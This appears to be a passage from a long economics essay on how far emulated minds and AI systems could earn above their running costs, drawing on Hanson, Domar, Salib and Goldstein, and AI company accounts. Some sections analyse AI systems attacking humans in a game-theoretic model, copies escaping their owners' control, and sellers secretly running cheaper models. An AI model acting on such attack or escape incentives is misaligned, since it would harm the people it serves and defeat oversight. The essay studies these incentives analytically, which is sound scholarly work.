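Shapiro and Stiglitz assume that all workers are identical. Dismissal therefore carries no stigma, because the next employer knows that the person is no worse than anyone else. Copies of one original start out identical, but families differ from one another, so employers would learn something about a whole family from the dismissal of one copy. They might then shun the family even without a formal rule. Shapiro and Stiglitz also doubt that a reputation for fairness can fully restrain employers, because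 applicants often know little about a firm's past dismissals. A family with copies in a thousand offices, however, would know a great deal about how employers behave.

Family liability has drawbacks. If an employer wrongly accuses each copy once a century on average, a family of 1,000 faces ten false accusations a year, and losing every job each time would ruin it. Fines would be more practical than mass dismissal. Hanson notes that families could insure against fines, but an insured family has less reason to keep its members honest unless the insurer checks on them and charges careless families more. Family liability also works only if copies care about their relatives, and he expects some families to be very loyal and others to fight constantly.

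### A copy that does not mind ending

The threat of dismissal works only on a worker who dislikes losing the job. Hanson thinks some people would see eviction from their hardware as death. Others might see it as little worse than forgetting a party after drinking too much, because an earlier version of them would survive. Hanson expects the second attitude to spread, because those who hold it will accept risky opportunities to copy themselves that others refuse.

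A copy with that attitude would lose little by shirking. If it felt only a tenth of the loss that the formula assumes, the premium would have to be ten times as large, or $3.05 in the first example. If it felt no loss, no wage would be high enough to deter shirking. Copies that their operators pause between jobs are similar, because they don't experience unemployment.

An employer would not pay $3.05 if checking one task in 170 cost about a cent. It could also hold the copy's family liable, since a copy that doesn't fear its own end may still care about its relatives' income. Or it could choose a mind that likes the work. The premium is proportional to e, so if effort costs a worker one cent an hour instead of ten, the premium in the first example falls from 30.5 cents to 3. If the law allowed them, threats and punishment could also replace pay, as they did under slavery.

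### Spending on a worker that pays for itself

Leibenstein's point about food applies most clearly to people who earn close to the physical minimum. Suppose a hungry labourer on $2 a day carries 10 sacks, a properly fed one on $3 carries 20, and one on $4 carries 24. Moving a sack then costs 20 cents at $2 a day, 15 cents at $3 and about 17 cents at $4. The employer gets the cheapest work by paying $3, even if people would accept $2. In the 1980s the economists Partha Dasgupta and Debraj Ray showed how this could leave the poorest people without work. People with some land already have food, so they are fit for work at a lower wage than people without land, and employers hire them first.

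Raff and Summers describe a case of this kind at Ford's first British factory, in Manchester. The manager, Percival Perry, at first paid the usual wage of about one and a half pounds a week. He then learned that a worker and his family needed three pounds to live adequately, so he raised everyone's pay to that level, and output rose substantially. He explained his policy to Henry Ford in 1912, two years before the five-dollar day.

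For a copy, hardware takes the place of food. An operator can run a copy with less memory or shorter rests to save money, but the copy may then do less work. In this invented example, the middle version is the cheapest:

| Version of the copy | Cost per hour | Tasks per hour | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced memory | $0.80 | 0.70 | $1.14 |
| Standard | $1.00 | 1.00 | $1.00 |
| Standard with pleasant virtual surroundings | $1.10 | 1.02 | $1.08 |

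An employer would pay for the standard version even if the reduced one were willing to work. The extra 20 cents counts as running cost because it is part of the cheapest way to get the work done. If the virtual surroundings raised output to 1.12 tasks an hour, their cost would count as running cost too.

The same test applies to paying for rest. If an emulated person works 16 hours and sleeps for eight, sleep adds 50 cents to the cost of each working hour. Ending the copy after every shift would save that money, but its replacement would not remember the previous day. Sleep therefore belongs in the running cost if remembering yesterday's work is worth more than 50 cents an hour to the employer. Whether the copy enjoys its rest matters for its welfare but not for this calculation.

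Employers can also save money by running some copies faster. Suppose 100 copies are waiting for a manager to make a decision that takes an hour at normal speed, and their idle hardware costs $80 an hour to rent. At ten times the normal speed, the manager costs $10 an hour instead of $1 but needs only six minutes. The decision still costs $1, and the employer saves $72 in rent. The manager's hourly pay is ten times higher, but so is its running cost, so its margin is still 1.

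Employers can't be sure that human workers will spend higher wages on food. Ford tried to control how its workers spent their money by sending 150 inspectors to their homes to look for drinking, gambling, dirt and a lack of savings. Workers who failed the inspection lost the extra pay until they improved. The operator of a copy doesn't need inspectors, because it can supply memory and computing directly. It can also measure how much each addition raises output, and stop when another cent of hardware no longer produces a cent's worth of extra work.

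### When the seller of an AI system might shirk

An AI system has no pay to lose, because its owner collects the money. If a customer offered a tip in a request and the answers improved, the offer would be working as an instruction rather than a wage.

The company that sells the system's work does have something to lose, and it can cut corners, for example by secretly running a smaller, cheaper model than the one its customers think they are paying for. Shapiro studied this problem in markets for ordinary goods and showed that reputation keeps a seller honest only if the price is far enough above cost to make each customer worth keeping.

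The wage formula gives a rough size for this premium. If the company could save 10 cents an hour by switching to the smaller model, and its customers took a year on average to notice, it would need to charge about 30 cents an hour above cost for honesty to be more profitable than switching. This assumes it would replace lost customers as quickly as unemployed workers found jobs in the first example. If customers reran a fixed set of test questions every few days, a premium of 0.3 cents would be enough.

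## How much can training costs and being the best add?

A company has to pay for training before it can sell a copy's work, and it can't recover that money if the price covers only the running cost. It can also charge more if its family of copies does a job better than any other. For the one-dollar copy, training adds about 20 cents an hour in a job with 10,000 copies, and being the best adds roughly three to ten cents.

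### Why running cost does not repay training

Suppose it costs $10 million to train a copy to prepare company tax returns, and 10,000 copies then work 5,000 hours each before the skill goes out of date. To recover the $10 million over those 50 million hours, the company has to charge 20 cents an hour on top of the $1.00 that hardware and energy cost.

Competition can still push the price down to $1.00. Once two companies have trained tax copies, neither can recover its training costs by refusing to sell. If both charge $1.20 an hour, either can take the other's customers by charging $1.19 and still make 19 cents on each extra hour. The other then charges $1.18, and undercutting stays profitable until the price reaches $1.00.

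A company that expects a price war won't train a copy unless something protects the price, such as owning the only file with the skill or signing contracts with customers before it spends the money. Customers have a reason to sign, because otherwise they get no tax copy. If several companies bid for those contracts, the price settles at $1.20, because a company that asks for more loses the work to one that asks only enough to cover its costs.

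The amount per hour depends mostly on how many copies share the training:

| Copies sharing $10 million of training | Added to each hour of work |
|---|---|
| 100 | $20.00 |
| 1,000 | $2.00 |
| 10,000 | $0.20 |
| 1,000,000 | $0.002 |

Copies with rare skills can therefore earn many times their running cost, while copies in common jobs earn almost no extra pay for their training. Hanson expects this pattern. In a passage of *The Age of Em* that Econlib quotes, he writes that pay will vary with the cost of learning a task, but not much with how clever, healthy or attractive a worker is. Lawyers would then cost little more than janitors, so employers would hire more lawyers for every janitor than they do today.

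Failed trainees add to the training cost. Hanson expects emulations to want trainees who vary a lot and workers who vary little, which makes sense if a family can copy its best trainee and drop the rest. If ten trainees cost $1 million each and only one is worth copying, the 20 cents pays for the full $10 million.

Interest adds to this, because the investor gets the money back over 5,000 hours, or about seven months. At 10% a year, interest raises the 20 cents to 20.6 cents. At 800% a year, a plausible rate in an economy that doubles every month, it raises the 20 cents to about 92 cents. Either way, the investor earns the same return as on any other loan.

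### How far a seller can raise its price

A family that is the only one with a skill can charge more than $1.20. How much more depends on how buyers respond to a higher price. Economists measure this with the elasticity of demand, E, which is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%.

Suppose the price is P and the running cost is c. Raising the price by 1% earns an extra 1% of P on every hour that still sells. It also loses E% of the hours, each of which was earning P − c. The seller should keep raising the price until the gain equals the loss:

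P = E × (P − c)

price ÷ cost = E ÷ (E − 1)

| Elasticity E | Best price for a copy that costs $1.00 an hour |
|---|---|
| 1.33 | $4.00 |
| 2 | $2.00 |
| 6 | $1.20 |
| 11 | $1.10 |
| 30 | $1.03 |

If E is 1 or less, the formula gives no answer, because every price rise increases profit. The seller then keeps raising the price until buyers start to look for alternatives.

In the earlier equation for total output, pay is proportional to L^(−b), where L is the number of workers, so the elasticity for the whole workforce, E, is 1 ÷ b. If one owner controlled all the copies and they did nearly all the work, the owner would charge $2.00 an hour with b = 0.5 and about $1.05 with b = 0.05.

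Rivals make E much larger, because buyers switch when a nearly equal copy costs less. Hanson expects an economy of emulations to have less variety and lower markups than today's.

The markup pays for training, so the training cost doesn't add to it. Elasticity determines what a seller can charge, and training cost determines how many sellers can cover their costs at that price. If E is 6 and each family sells 100 million hours at $1.20, which is 20 cents above running cost, each earns $20 million from training that cost $10 million. Other investors then train rival families until each family's sales fall to 50 million hours, where the 20 cents just covers the training cost.

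### What does Hanson predict?

Under Hanson's factor of four, a copy that costs one dollar to run could earn up to $3 above its running cost, but we can't tell from this limit what a typical copy would earn.

Hanson's other statements are vaguer or lower. He writes that most copies will fill jobs worth a few times the cost of their hardware. In MIT IDE's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, he says that wages will "barely cover the cost for an em to exist". A commenter on his blog, Overcoming Bias, attributes a figure of about double the hardware cost to chapter 12 of *The Age of Em*. Hanson's summary of that chapter, which covers labour, gives the factor of four.

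Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2016) asked whether wages would be 50% above subsistence or 1%. The reviewer thought Hanson's book hinted at 50%, and worried that short summaries would hide the difference. An unsigned reply is apparently from Hanson, since he admits in it that he should have been clearer. He guesses that 10% is typical, with variation between individuals.

These figures are compatible if the factor of four allows for rare jobs with expensive training, while the 10% applies to typical jobs. On that reading, Hanson expects most copies to earn about 10% above running cost.

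### The best mind out of ten billion

Hanson shows how being the best could produce a margin of about this size in *Boost For Being Best*, a blog post with new text for the paperback edition of his book. Even under the strongest competition, he argues, the best family can charge for the difference between its productivity and that of the second-best family. The calculation has four steps:

1. Suppose skill at a job follows a bell curve. Among 10 billion people, the best is on average 6.4 standard deviations above the mean. The second-best is about 0.147 standard deviations below the best, and the third-best another 0.075 below that.
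2. Wages today roughly follow a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve. If productivity does the same, a person z standard deviations above the mean produces e^(s × z) times as much as the median person, where s measures the spread. Hanson's results imply that s is about 0.23.
3. The best person is then e^(0.23 × 6.4), or about 4.4 times, as productive as the median. Hanson says four to five times.
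4. The best person is e^(0.23 × 0.147), or about 1.034 times, as productive as the second-best, and about 1.052 times as productive as the third-best.

An employer who can hire the second-best family for $1.00 an hour will pay the best one up to $1.034, so being the best is worth up to 3.4 cents an hour. The factor of 4.4 has no effect on pay, because copies of the second-best mind could fill every job. One reader objected that the best worker's lead over the median grows enormously in harder jobs, but that would raise the copy's pay only if its lead over the second-best family grew too.

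The 3.4 cents would go to ordinary copies as well as to a few stars. When another reader asked why the top family's leisure mattered, Hanson answered that almost all emulations would be the very best at what they do.

But 3.4 cents is an average, and the lead would differ from trade to trade. Gaps at the top of a bell curve are mostly small, with a few large ones. The premium would be below 2.4 cents in half of all trades and above 8 cents in about one in ten.

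Hanson expresses the premium as leisure. He assumes that a copy is most productive when it works 70 hours a week, or ten hours a day. Taking off 3.4% of that time gives the copy about 20 extra minutes of free time a day, or two minutes for each hour of work. This is in addition to the breaks it needs to work well. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) quotes the book's estimate that tiredness lowers performance by 0.1% a minute and rest restores 1% a minute, so about a tenth of the working day should go on breaks. Because those six minutes an hour make up for the work time they use, they are part of the running cost.

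The 20 minutes may be an underestimate, because Hanson treats every minute of work as equally productive. If ten hours is the most productive day, the last few minutes add almost nothing. Suppose output falls with the square of the distance from ten hours, and reaches zero when the copy does no work. The copy could then cut its day to a little over eight hours and lose only 3.4% of its output. The premium would still be 3.4 cents, but it would buy much more rest.

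Hanson gives four reasons for thinking that the premium itself is larger:

- **Fewer candidates.** Employers will want minds within a certain age range, so the pool is smaller than 10 billion and the gaps at the top are wider. The effect is small. With one billion people, the premium rises only to about 3.6 cents. If the market had emulations of only 1,000 people chosen at random, it would be about seven cents.
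- **More extreme talent.** Most human characteristics produce more outliers than a bell curve does, which widens the gap between the best and the second-best.
- **Differences in wealth.** Over 11 years, each of the five richest people in the world was on average about 10% richer than the next. If the incomes of the top families differed as much, the best could take an extra hour off each day, and the one-dollar copy would earn ten cents.
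- **Cooperation.** If the two best families agreed on wages and competed only with the third, they could take 30 and 10 minutes off instead of 20 and none. In money, that is about 5.2 and 1.7 cents.

He concludes that the best workers could plausibly have two to six extra minutes of leisure per hour, or about three to ten cents. The top of this range rests on the comparison with the very rich, which is weak evidence because fortunes grow through investment and luck over decades. A 10% gap in wealth between two billionaires does not imply a 10% gap in skill.

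Training costs can raise the most the best family can charge, depending on whether the second-best family has already trained for the job. If it hasn't, it needs $1.20 an hour to make training worthwhile, and the best family can charge 3.4% more, about $1.24. If it has, it will accept anything above $1.00, so the best family can charge only $1.034 and loses most of what it spent on training.

### Would copies undercut their own family?

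All of this assumes that copies of the best mind don't compete with one another. A reader commenting on the post argued that they would. Whenever computing capacity becomes free, its owner will auction it to the highest bidder, and many copies would bid everything they earn because they just barely prefer running on those terms to death. If a copy earns more than its computing costs, an identical copy will offer to work for a cent less, until pay equals the cost of the hardware.

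Hanson answered that families would prevent this by contract. The family would pay for training and marketing in return for a share of its members' wages. A member could make a copy to fill a new job only if the copy paid that share too, so the copy couldn't accept a job that paid only subsistence.

The critic replied that no contract enforces itself, and that a copy facing deletion has nothing to lose by breaking one. If even one copy defected, other employers could hire copies of it at a lower price, and the family would lose its margin. A family that owned its members outright would need better data security than any that exists today to stop people from helping them escape. Hanson still maintained that families need such contracts to cover fixed costs, and that those without them go bankrupt and disappear.

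Hanson's answer explains why families that can't enforce their contracts would die out, but it does not show that any family could enforce them. The critic's argument also has a gap, because the family could threaten the employer instead of the copy. Suppose a defector offers its work for $1.10 an hour when the family charges $1.20. An employer who accepts and makes 10,000 copies of it saves $5 million if each copy works 5,000 hours. The family could sue the employer for that money, much as software companies take legal action against businesses that run unlicensed programs. The employer could not easily claim to have hired the copy by mistake, since Hanson expects emulations to be able to verify one another's identity.

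Hanson is right only if courts recognize a family's claim on its members' work everywhere that employers can run copies. The critic's argument requires that a defector be able to take its file beyond those courts' reach and still sell its work to customers. If even one place allows this, a single defector could supply as many workers as the customers want.

Suppose the critic is right and pay for tax copies falls to $1.00. Nobody would then spend $10 million on the next round of training, and after a change in the law no copy would know the new rules. Employers who needed tax returns would have to pay for training themselves, still at about 20 cents an hour, but as a separate bill rather than as part of the copy's pay. By contrast, nobody has to pay the 3.4 cents for being the best to get the work done, so it disappears if the family can't control its members.

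### What AI companies charge today

An AI system can't defect from the company that owns it, so as long as nobody else obtains the file, AI companies are in the position Hanson's families would like to be in. Their accounts show how far prices can rise above running cost under those conditions. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its accounts in October 2026 before selling shares to the public.

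| Period | Revenue | Spending on compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of that spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | | | about $0.40 |
| October–December 2025 | | | just under $0.70 |
| January–March 2026 | $4.7 billion | about $3.4 billion | about $1.40 |
| April–June 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 |
| July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 |

The early 2025 figure comes from *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026), and the figures for the end of 2025 and the spring of 2026 come from *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). Sacra, a research company, reports the latest compute spending and the nine-month total, from which the January–March figures can be calculated by subtraction.

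Sacra points out that the spending includes training new models as well as answering customers' requests. Answering requests can't cost more than all the computing together, so between July and September customers paid on average at least 1.72 times the computing cost of serving them. If computing was the only cost of supplying the service, the gross margin, which is the share of the price left after that cost, was at least 42%.

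The true figure could be much higher. Palazzolo's article on the accounts in The Information is titled *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. If that 85% is the gross margin on computing for April to June, a copy with a running cost of $1.00 would be selling for $6.67, and only about 31% of the computing bill went on serving customers.

Most of that money goes back into other costs. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, Anthropic's operating margin between July and September was 15% before pay in shares and charitable donations, so it took in $1.18 for every dollar of its other costs. Including shares and donations, it made an operating loss of $567 million. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025, or 38 cents of revenue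 for each dollar of costs.

These accounts loosely fit the theory that prices have to exceed running cost by enough to repay training costs. Both companies are growing fast, and this year's training produces next year's sales, so one year's profit or loss doesn't show whether training pays off.

Competition is already reducing the price. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters, or about 3.4% of what it would otherwise have earned. But margins shrank mainly because the company had to buy expensive computing at short notice, so some of its surplus went to the owners of scarce hardware.

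A surplus of hardware could push prices below the full running cost. Tully counts $630 billion of contracts for computing, 70% of which Anthropic can't cancel, but its customers can leave at any time, according to the headline of Kahn (2026), *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. A company that has to pay for the chips anyway gains from any sale that covers the small extra cost of using them. The owner of the one-dollar copy would likewise keep selling its work for anything above the 20 cents of energy.

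Prices also follow running costs within a single service. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value Not Price* (2026) notes that Anthropic charges five times as much for the text its Opus model writes as for the text it reads, and that OpenAI charges six times as much for Sol and Luna. A model can read a whole prompt in one pass, but it needs another full pass for each token it writes. PitchBook concludes that the price difference reflects costs, not a higher markup on writing.

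### How long does a lead last?

The best mind in ten billion might stay ahead for years because human talent at the top changes slowly, but an AI company's lead disappears much faster. Epoch AI found in a March 2025 study that the price of a given level of performance on several tests fell 50-fold a year at the median, with rates from 9-fold to 900-fold depending on the task.

Even at nine-fold a year, the price of a given quality of work halves in less than four months. If costs fall at that rate too, a rival that follows the same path as the leader, but some time behind, has to spend more to do the same work:

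| Rival's delay | Rival's cost for work that costs the leader $1.00 |
|---|---|
| One week | $1.04 |
| One month | $1.20 |
| Three months | $1.73 |
| Six months | $3.00 |

The leader can charge up to the rival's cost. Hanson's 3.4 cents for being the best human mind corresponds to a lead of five or six days, and his factor of four corresponds to a lead of about seven and a half months.

The same speed makes the cost of training harder to earn back. Suppose the price of the tax copy's work falls nine-fold a year because rivals keep improving, while the copy still costs $1.00 an hour to run. If the price starts at $1.20, it reaches $1.00 in 30 days, and 10,000 copies earn back only about $700,000 of the $10 million. The price has to start at about $1.88 for the copies to earn back all of it. It then falls to $1.00 in 15 weeks, and over that time the copies earn an average of 40 cents an hour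 above running cost, about twice the 20 cents in the original example.

The owner could extend that period by making the copy cheaper to run, because some of the improvements that help rivals would help its own software too. It could also sell to more customers. With 100,000 copies at work instead of 10,000, the price would only have to start at about $1.24.

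## Who gets the margin when the worker is owned, and could law change it?

The tax copy described earlier could sell its work for up to about $1.24 an hour. Who gets each part of that money depends on whether the copy is free, owned or stolen.

| Arrangement | $1.00 running cost | 20 cents for training | 4 cents for being the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company owns the copy | Hardware and energy suppliers | Company | Company |
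| The copy is free and repays its family | Hardware and energy suppliers | Family | Copy or family, depending on their contract |
| A thief runs a stolen file | Hardware and energy suppliers | Thief | Thief |

Two copies can therefore have the same income margin while one of them builds up savings and the other has no money at all.

Today's AI systems are all in the position of the company's copy. Salib and Goldstein (2026) explain in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that a court will not enforce a promise to pay an AI system for its work. If the customer does pay, the system's owner can take the money. The owner can also forbid the deal, delete the system for refusing an order, or promise it a share of the proceeds and then withhold it.

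### When does it pay to own a worker?

In 1550 Russian peasants were free to leave their landlords, and a century later they were serfs. The economist Evsey Domar tried to explain this in *The Causes of Slavery* (1969). Suppose a country has so much unused land that anyone can farm a plot and make $5 a day. A landowner has to offer a labourer at least $5, and the labourer produces about $5 worth of grain, so the landowner gains nothing. But a landowner who can stop the labourer from leaving has to provide only subsistence, say $2 a day, and keeps the other $3. Domar concluded that free land, free peasants and landowners who don't work can never all exist together, though any two of them can.

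Russia fits this quite well. Moscow spent 50 of the 103 years from 1492 to 1595 at war with Poland-Lithuania and Sweden, and it paid its soldiers in land because taxes could not support them. Its conquests along the Volga then drew peasants away to better soil. Landowners competed for the labourers who remained, and the government gradually took away the peasants' right to move.

Domar's argument also explains how slavery can fade without a campaign against it. As population grows, land becomes scarce and a free labourer's pay falls towards $2 a day. Owning a worker then saves almost nothing over hiring one, and a free worker is probably less trouble. Serfdom was declining in western Europe by 1300, when the population was dense.

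England after the Black Death is harder for Domar's theory to explain. The plague made labour scarce again, so serfdom should have returned, but it did not. Domar admits that his model is of little use here and suggests a political reason, which is that landowners did not unite behind a ban on peasants moving because those who had lost the most peasants wanted to attract them from other estates. High wages give employers a motive to enslave workers, but employers also need a government that is willing and able to help.

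Domar also worked out when a profit-seeking owner would free a slave and hire a free worker instead:

free worker's output − slave's output > free worker's wage − slave's subsistence

Suppose a slave produces $6 a day and costs $2, while a free worker would produce $8 and cost $5 in wages. The owner makes $4 a day from the slave and would make only $3 from the free worker, so the owner keeps the slave even though the country loses $2 of output a day. If the free wage falls to $3, the owner would make $5 from the free worker and does better to end the slavery.

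### What would owning a copy bring in?

Hanson applies the same reasoning to emulations in Overcoming Bias' *Min Em Wage Enslaves?* He argues that if an emulation costs $10 a year to create and the market wage is $100, many people will be tempted to copy emulations in secret and force them to work. If wages are close to cost, they have little to gain. A reader's comment under Overcoming Bias' *The Future of Slavery* adds that when copies earn only 0.1% more than subsistence, guarding them uses up the whole profit if it costs 0.1% as much as running them. Customers with even a slight preference for buying from free workers would then put the slave owner out of business.

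This argument has a gap, because a thief doesn't pay for training. A legal owner who has trained the one-dollar tax copy gains about 4 cents an hour by owning it instead of hiring a free copy like it. A thief gains 24 cents. In a job where only 1,000 copies share the $10 million training cost, a thief gains more than $2 an hour, which is over twice the running cost. Low margins therefore protect copies in common jobs from theft much better than copies with rare skills.

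Domar's argument also concerns people who have to lose their freedom before anyone can own them, whereas AI systems begin as property. When margins are low, owning an AI system brings little gain, but it also adds no cost as long as the system doesn't resist, so the owner has no reason to give it up.

### When would owners use force?

Caplan (2016) is much more pessimistic than Hanson, and predicts that a large majority of emulations would effectively be slaves. He expects most people to feel little sympathy for software and the law to follow their feelings. People would also choose which brains to copy, and could pick docile ones. He thinks the only selfish reason not to treat workers as slaves is that employers don't know how much each worker can do. With copies, an employer could give a few dozen of them life-or-death incentives, see what they achieve, and then punish any other copy that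 does worse.

Whether this would be profitable depends on the job. In *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective*, the economic historian Fenoaltea (1984) distinguishes work that mainly needs effort from work that mainly needs care. Fear can make people dig or carry faster, and an overseer can see whether they are doing it. Frightened people are worse at careful work, and resentful ones can do expensive damage, so owners tend to offer rewards for that work instead.

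He finds this pattern in many places. At the silver mines of Potosí, in what is now Bolivia, unfree workers carried and ground the ore, while the skilled men who cut it from the rock were free. On cotton plantations in the American South, each slave worked with about $200 of easily damaged property, an eighth of the price of a strong field hand. A Roman slave who tended vines looked after plantings that cost about five times the slave's own price. Rewards could include the chance to buy freedom, and skilled slaves had that chance more often than field hands.

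Hanson's reply to Caplan uses similar reasoning. He describes four ways to divide control over a worker:

- **Full control.** The owner directs the work closely and uses pain as a threat.
- **Mixed control.** The slave decides how to do much of the work and keeps some of the income.
- **Debt.** The worker chooses a job and a home but owes a fixed sum, a share of earnings, or both.
- **Ransom.** The owner sells the rights back to the worker or the worker's associates.

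Hanson expects most jobs for emulations to be complex, which makes full control inefficient. He thinks debt would motivate workers about as well as any form of slavery, so owners would have little reason to prefer slavery. But debt can still take the whole margin. A copy that owes 24 cents an hour for its training and its family's reputation can choose where it works and still have nothing left after paying that debt and its hardware costs.

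The disagreement depends largely on how easily an owner can judge the work. In the earlier example, repeating one task in 170 was enough to police a copy at little cost, which supports Caplan where work is easy to check. Peter McCluskey, a reader of his post, points out that fast emulations would be harder to monitor. Hanson told io9 that a typical office emulation might run a thousand times faster than a person. An owner who looked in once a day would then see each worker's results only about once every three years of the worker's time. The owner could have other copies do the checking, but would then have to trust them. In jobs that nobody can check for years, even an owned copy might receive some of the 20-cent premium worked out earlier, as money, free time or a chance of freedom.

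### Letting AI systems earn and own

Legal scholar Salib and philosopher Goldstein want the law to let advanced AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as corporations already can. Their main aim is to protect people. They present their argument as a game between humans and AI systems with different goals. If both sides attack, each gets 1,000 points. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000. Each side scores more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack.

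A right not to be deleted would not reliably prevent this, because it makes humans worse off and they might later withdraw it. Enforceable contracts make both sides better off. In the model, each trade under such a contract is worth 3 points to each side, so after 1,667 trades each side has earned more than it could by attacking.

Low pay weakens this argument, because the 3 points are what an AI system gains from a trade after its costs. If competition among AI systems cut that gain to 0.03, it would take about 167,000 trades for peace to be worth more than attacking. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the lower value that people and AI systems may put on later gains, and expect that including it would only increase the number of trades needed. That is true only if the discount is small. If each 3-point trade counted for 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series would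 be worth only 3,000 points, which is less than attacking. The argument also requires human work to stay useful to AI systems.

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi argues that AI systems with savings would want to protect property law, even if the humans they shared it with lived entirely off investments. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI laboratories. He compares these systems to the 49 American states other than Alaska, which could seize the roughly $1 trillion of private and local wealth there by changing the law or winning a war. He thinks they don't because nobody's property would feel safe afterwards.

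In the interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Filan objects that Alaskans still produce things, while people living off investments would not, so AI systems could agree to take property only from those who do no useful work. Assadi answers that each generation of AI systems would expect to become obsolete in turn and would fear being next. Filan replies that humans kill pigs without worrying about the example this sets for stronger minds. Assadi thinks AI systems would be more careful, because they would know that more capable systems were coming.

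Filan also asks who would pay to train an AI system that could keep its wages, which makes the proposal look like a hidden pause on AI development. Assadi first answers that companies would train systems that willingly hand their wages over. He likes the proposal partly because it gives companies a commercial reason to make AI systems share their goals. But Filan points out that a company able to do this could make its systems do anything else it wanted, so property rights would add little safety. Assadi replies that later systems may drift from the goals of earlier ones, and people will need the protection of property rights then.

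His other answer is to let the developer keep a share of the wages, like a tax. Suppose the share is 10%. Free tax copies can pay their running cost from the remaining 90% as long as their work sells for $1.11 an hour, so competition could push the price down to that level. The developer would receive 11 cents an hour instead of 20, and would need 90 million hours of work to recover its $10 million instead of 50 million. A larger share would let it recover the money sooner but would also raise the price. In either case, competition leaves the copies with only their running cost. The right to own property affects a copy's income only when the copy earns more than that, such as the 4 cents for being the best.

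### Could a paid copy grow rich?

A copy that earns exactly its running cost spends all its income on hardware and energy, so it saves nothing. If all AI systems were in this position, giving them property rights would leave nearly all wealth with the people who owned machines, land and companies.

Competition also pushes companies' revenue down towards their costs, yet some earn more than they spend, invest the difference and gain lasting advantages from their size. Some AI systems could do the same, depending on how far their pay is above their running cost.

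A copy that saves 4 cents an hour puts aside about $350 a year. If it invests the money at 10%, it takes about 19 years to save the $17,520 price of its machine. The machine's owner collects 20 cents an hour in interest, five times what the copy saves. If the owners spend that interest and the copies save every cent, the copies could buy all their machines after 19 years. If the owners reinvest even half of it, their wealth grows faster than the copies' for many years.

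A large family could grow faster than this suggests. With 10,000 copies at work, it would save $3.5 million a year, enough to pay for another $10 million round of training in about three years. If the training kept the family ahead of its rivals or opened up a second trade, it would grow the way a successful company does.

### Minimum wages and limits on copying

A government could try to keep copies' pay high without changing who owns them, for example by setting a minimum wage of $1.50 an hour. If pay falls with the square root of the number of workers, as in the earlier example with b = 0.5, employers would then hire only 44% as many copies as at $1.00. Free copies that kept their jobs would earn 50 cents more an hour, but if a company owned the copies, it would get that money instead.

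An hourly minimum is easy to avoid because an operator can change a copy's speed. A copy running at double speed can charge $2.00 an hour, well above the minimum, and still have a margin of 1. Requiring pay of at least 1.5 times the running cost would stop this, but an employer could still take back the extra 50 cents per dollar of running cost as a fee for training or virtual housing.

Employers could also buy the work from somewhere with no minimum, since a copy can send a finished tax return from anywhere. Or they could run copies in secret, and the higher the minimum, the more they would gain by doing so.

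The same problem affects limits on the number of copies. As worked out earlier, keeping pay at $10 an hour might mean allowing only one in a hundred of the workers who would exist at $1 an hour. Anyone running a hidden copy would then make $9 an hour after costs and could pay for the machine in less than three months. If inspectors took ten years on average to find a hidden machine, the fine would have to be at least $788,000 to make hiding it unprofitable. If the limit raised pay by only 10 cents an hour, a fine of $8,760 would be enough.

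Hanson thinks that reliably finding hidden copies could require continual inspection of every object that might contain a computer. This is too pessimistic about the near future, because a human-scale emulation would need thousands of present-day chips, and a building full of chips is hard to hide. His concern becomes more realistic as hardware shrinks. His remedy is to let pay fall close to running cost, so that enslaving copies would bring little profit. That would reduce the temptation to kidnap copies, but it gives up on raising their pay.

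The gain from a limit goes to whoever holds the permits. An AI company with permits for all its systems would collect the extra $9 an hour. If the government auctioned the permits every year, it would collect most of the money. A free copy would get the extra pay only if it owned its permit and could not sell it or sign it away.

### Taxes on copies and computing

A 50-cent tax on each hour of a copy's work would raise the price from $1.00 to $1.50 and reduce the number of copies as much as the minimum wage would. The government would receive the 50 cents, and the copy's margin would still be 1 because the tax would be part of its running cost. Any benefit to copies or people would depend on how the government spent the money.

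A tax on computing would work similarly. Hardware accounts for 80 cents of the dollar it takes to run the copy, so a 50% tax on machine rents would add 40 cents. This tax would be simpler to collect because officials would not have to decide which programs count as workers, but it would also fall on people who rent computers to forecast the weather or edit films.

Operators could avoid either tax by moving to a country without one. A government could respond by taxing customers who buy a copy's work, wherever the copy runs. But foreign companies could still use untaxed copies to design a product, such as a car, and sell it for less than local companies could.

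The government could instead tax only what copies earn above their running cost. A 50% tax on the 4 cents for being the best would take 2 cents without making any copy unprofitable to run. The tax would raise little money when margins are small. It would also be hard to enforce on AI systems that owned their own businesses, because computing a system bought for its own enjoyment would look much the same in the accounts as computing it bought for work.

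### A shared fund or a gift from the copier

Copies could also live partly on investments. How well this works depends on whether the money comes from a shared fund or from whoever makes the copy. According to *Superintelligence 17*, a reading group's summary of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expects that if new minds receive resources from a common pool, their numbers will grow until resources run short. The same would happen to humans, but much more slowly.

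Suppose a fund pays out $1 million an hour, shared equally among 10,000 copies, so each gets $100. One family has 100 copies and makes 100 more. The payment per copy falls to about $99, but the family's total rises from $10,000 an hour to about $19,800. Every family has the same reason to copy, but if they all do, they all end up poorer. If the number of copies doubles every month, the payment per copy falls to the $1.00 running cost in less than seven months.

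Like the public support for copies discussed earlier, the fund lowers pay. A copy that receives 50 cents an hour from it can accept 50 cents for its work. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, warn that population growth of this kind would make claims on public payments "effectively insatiable". A reader of the summary noticed a similar problem with elections. If every mind has a vote and minds are cheap to copy, a rich family can buy votes by copying itself.

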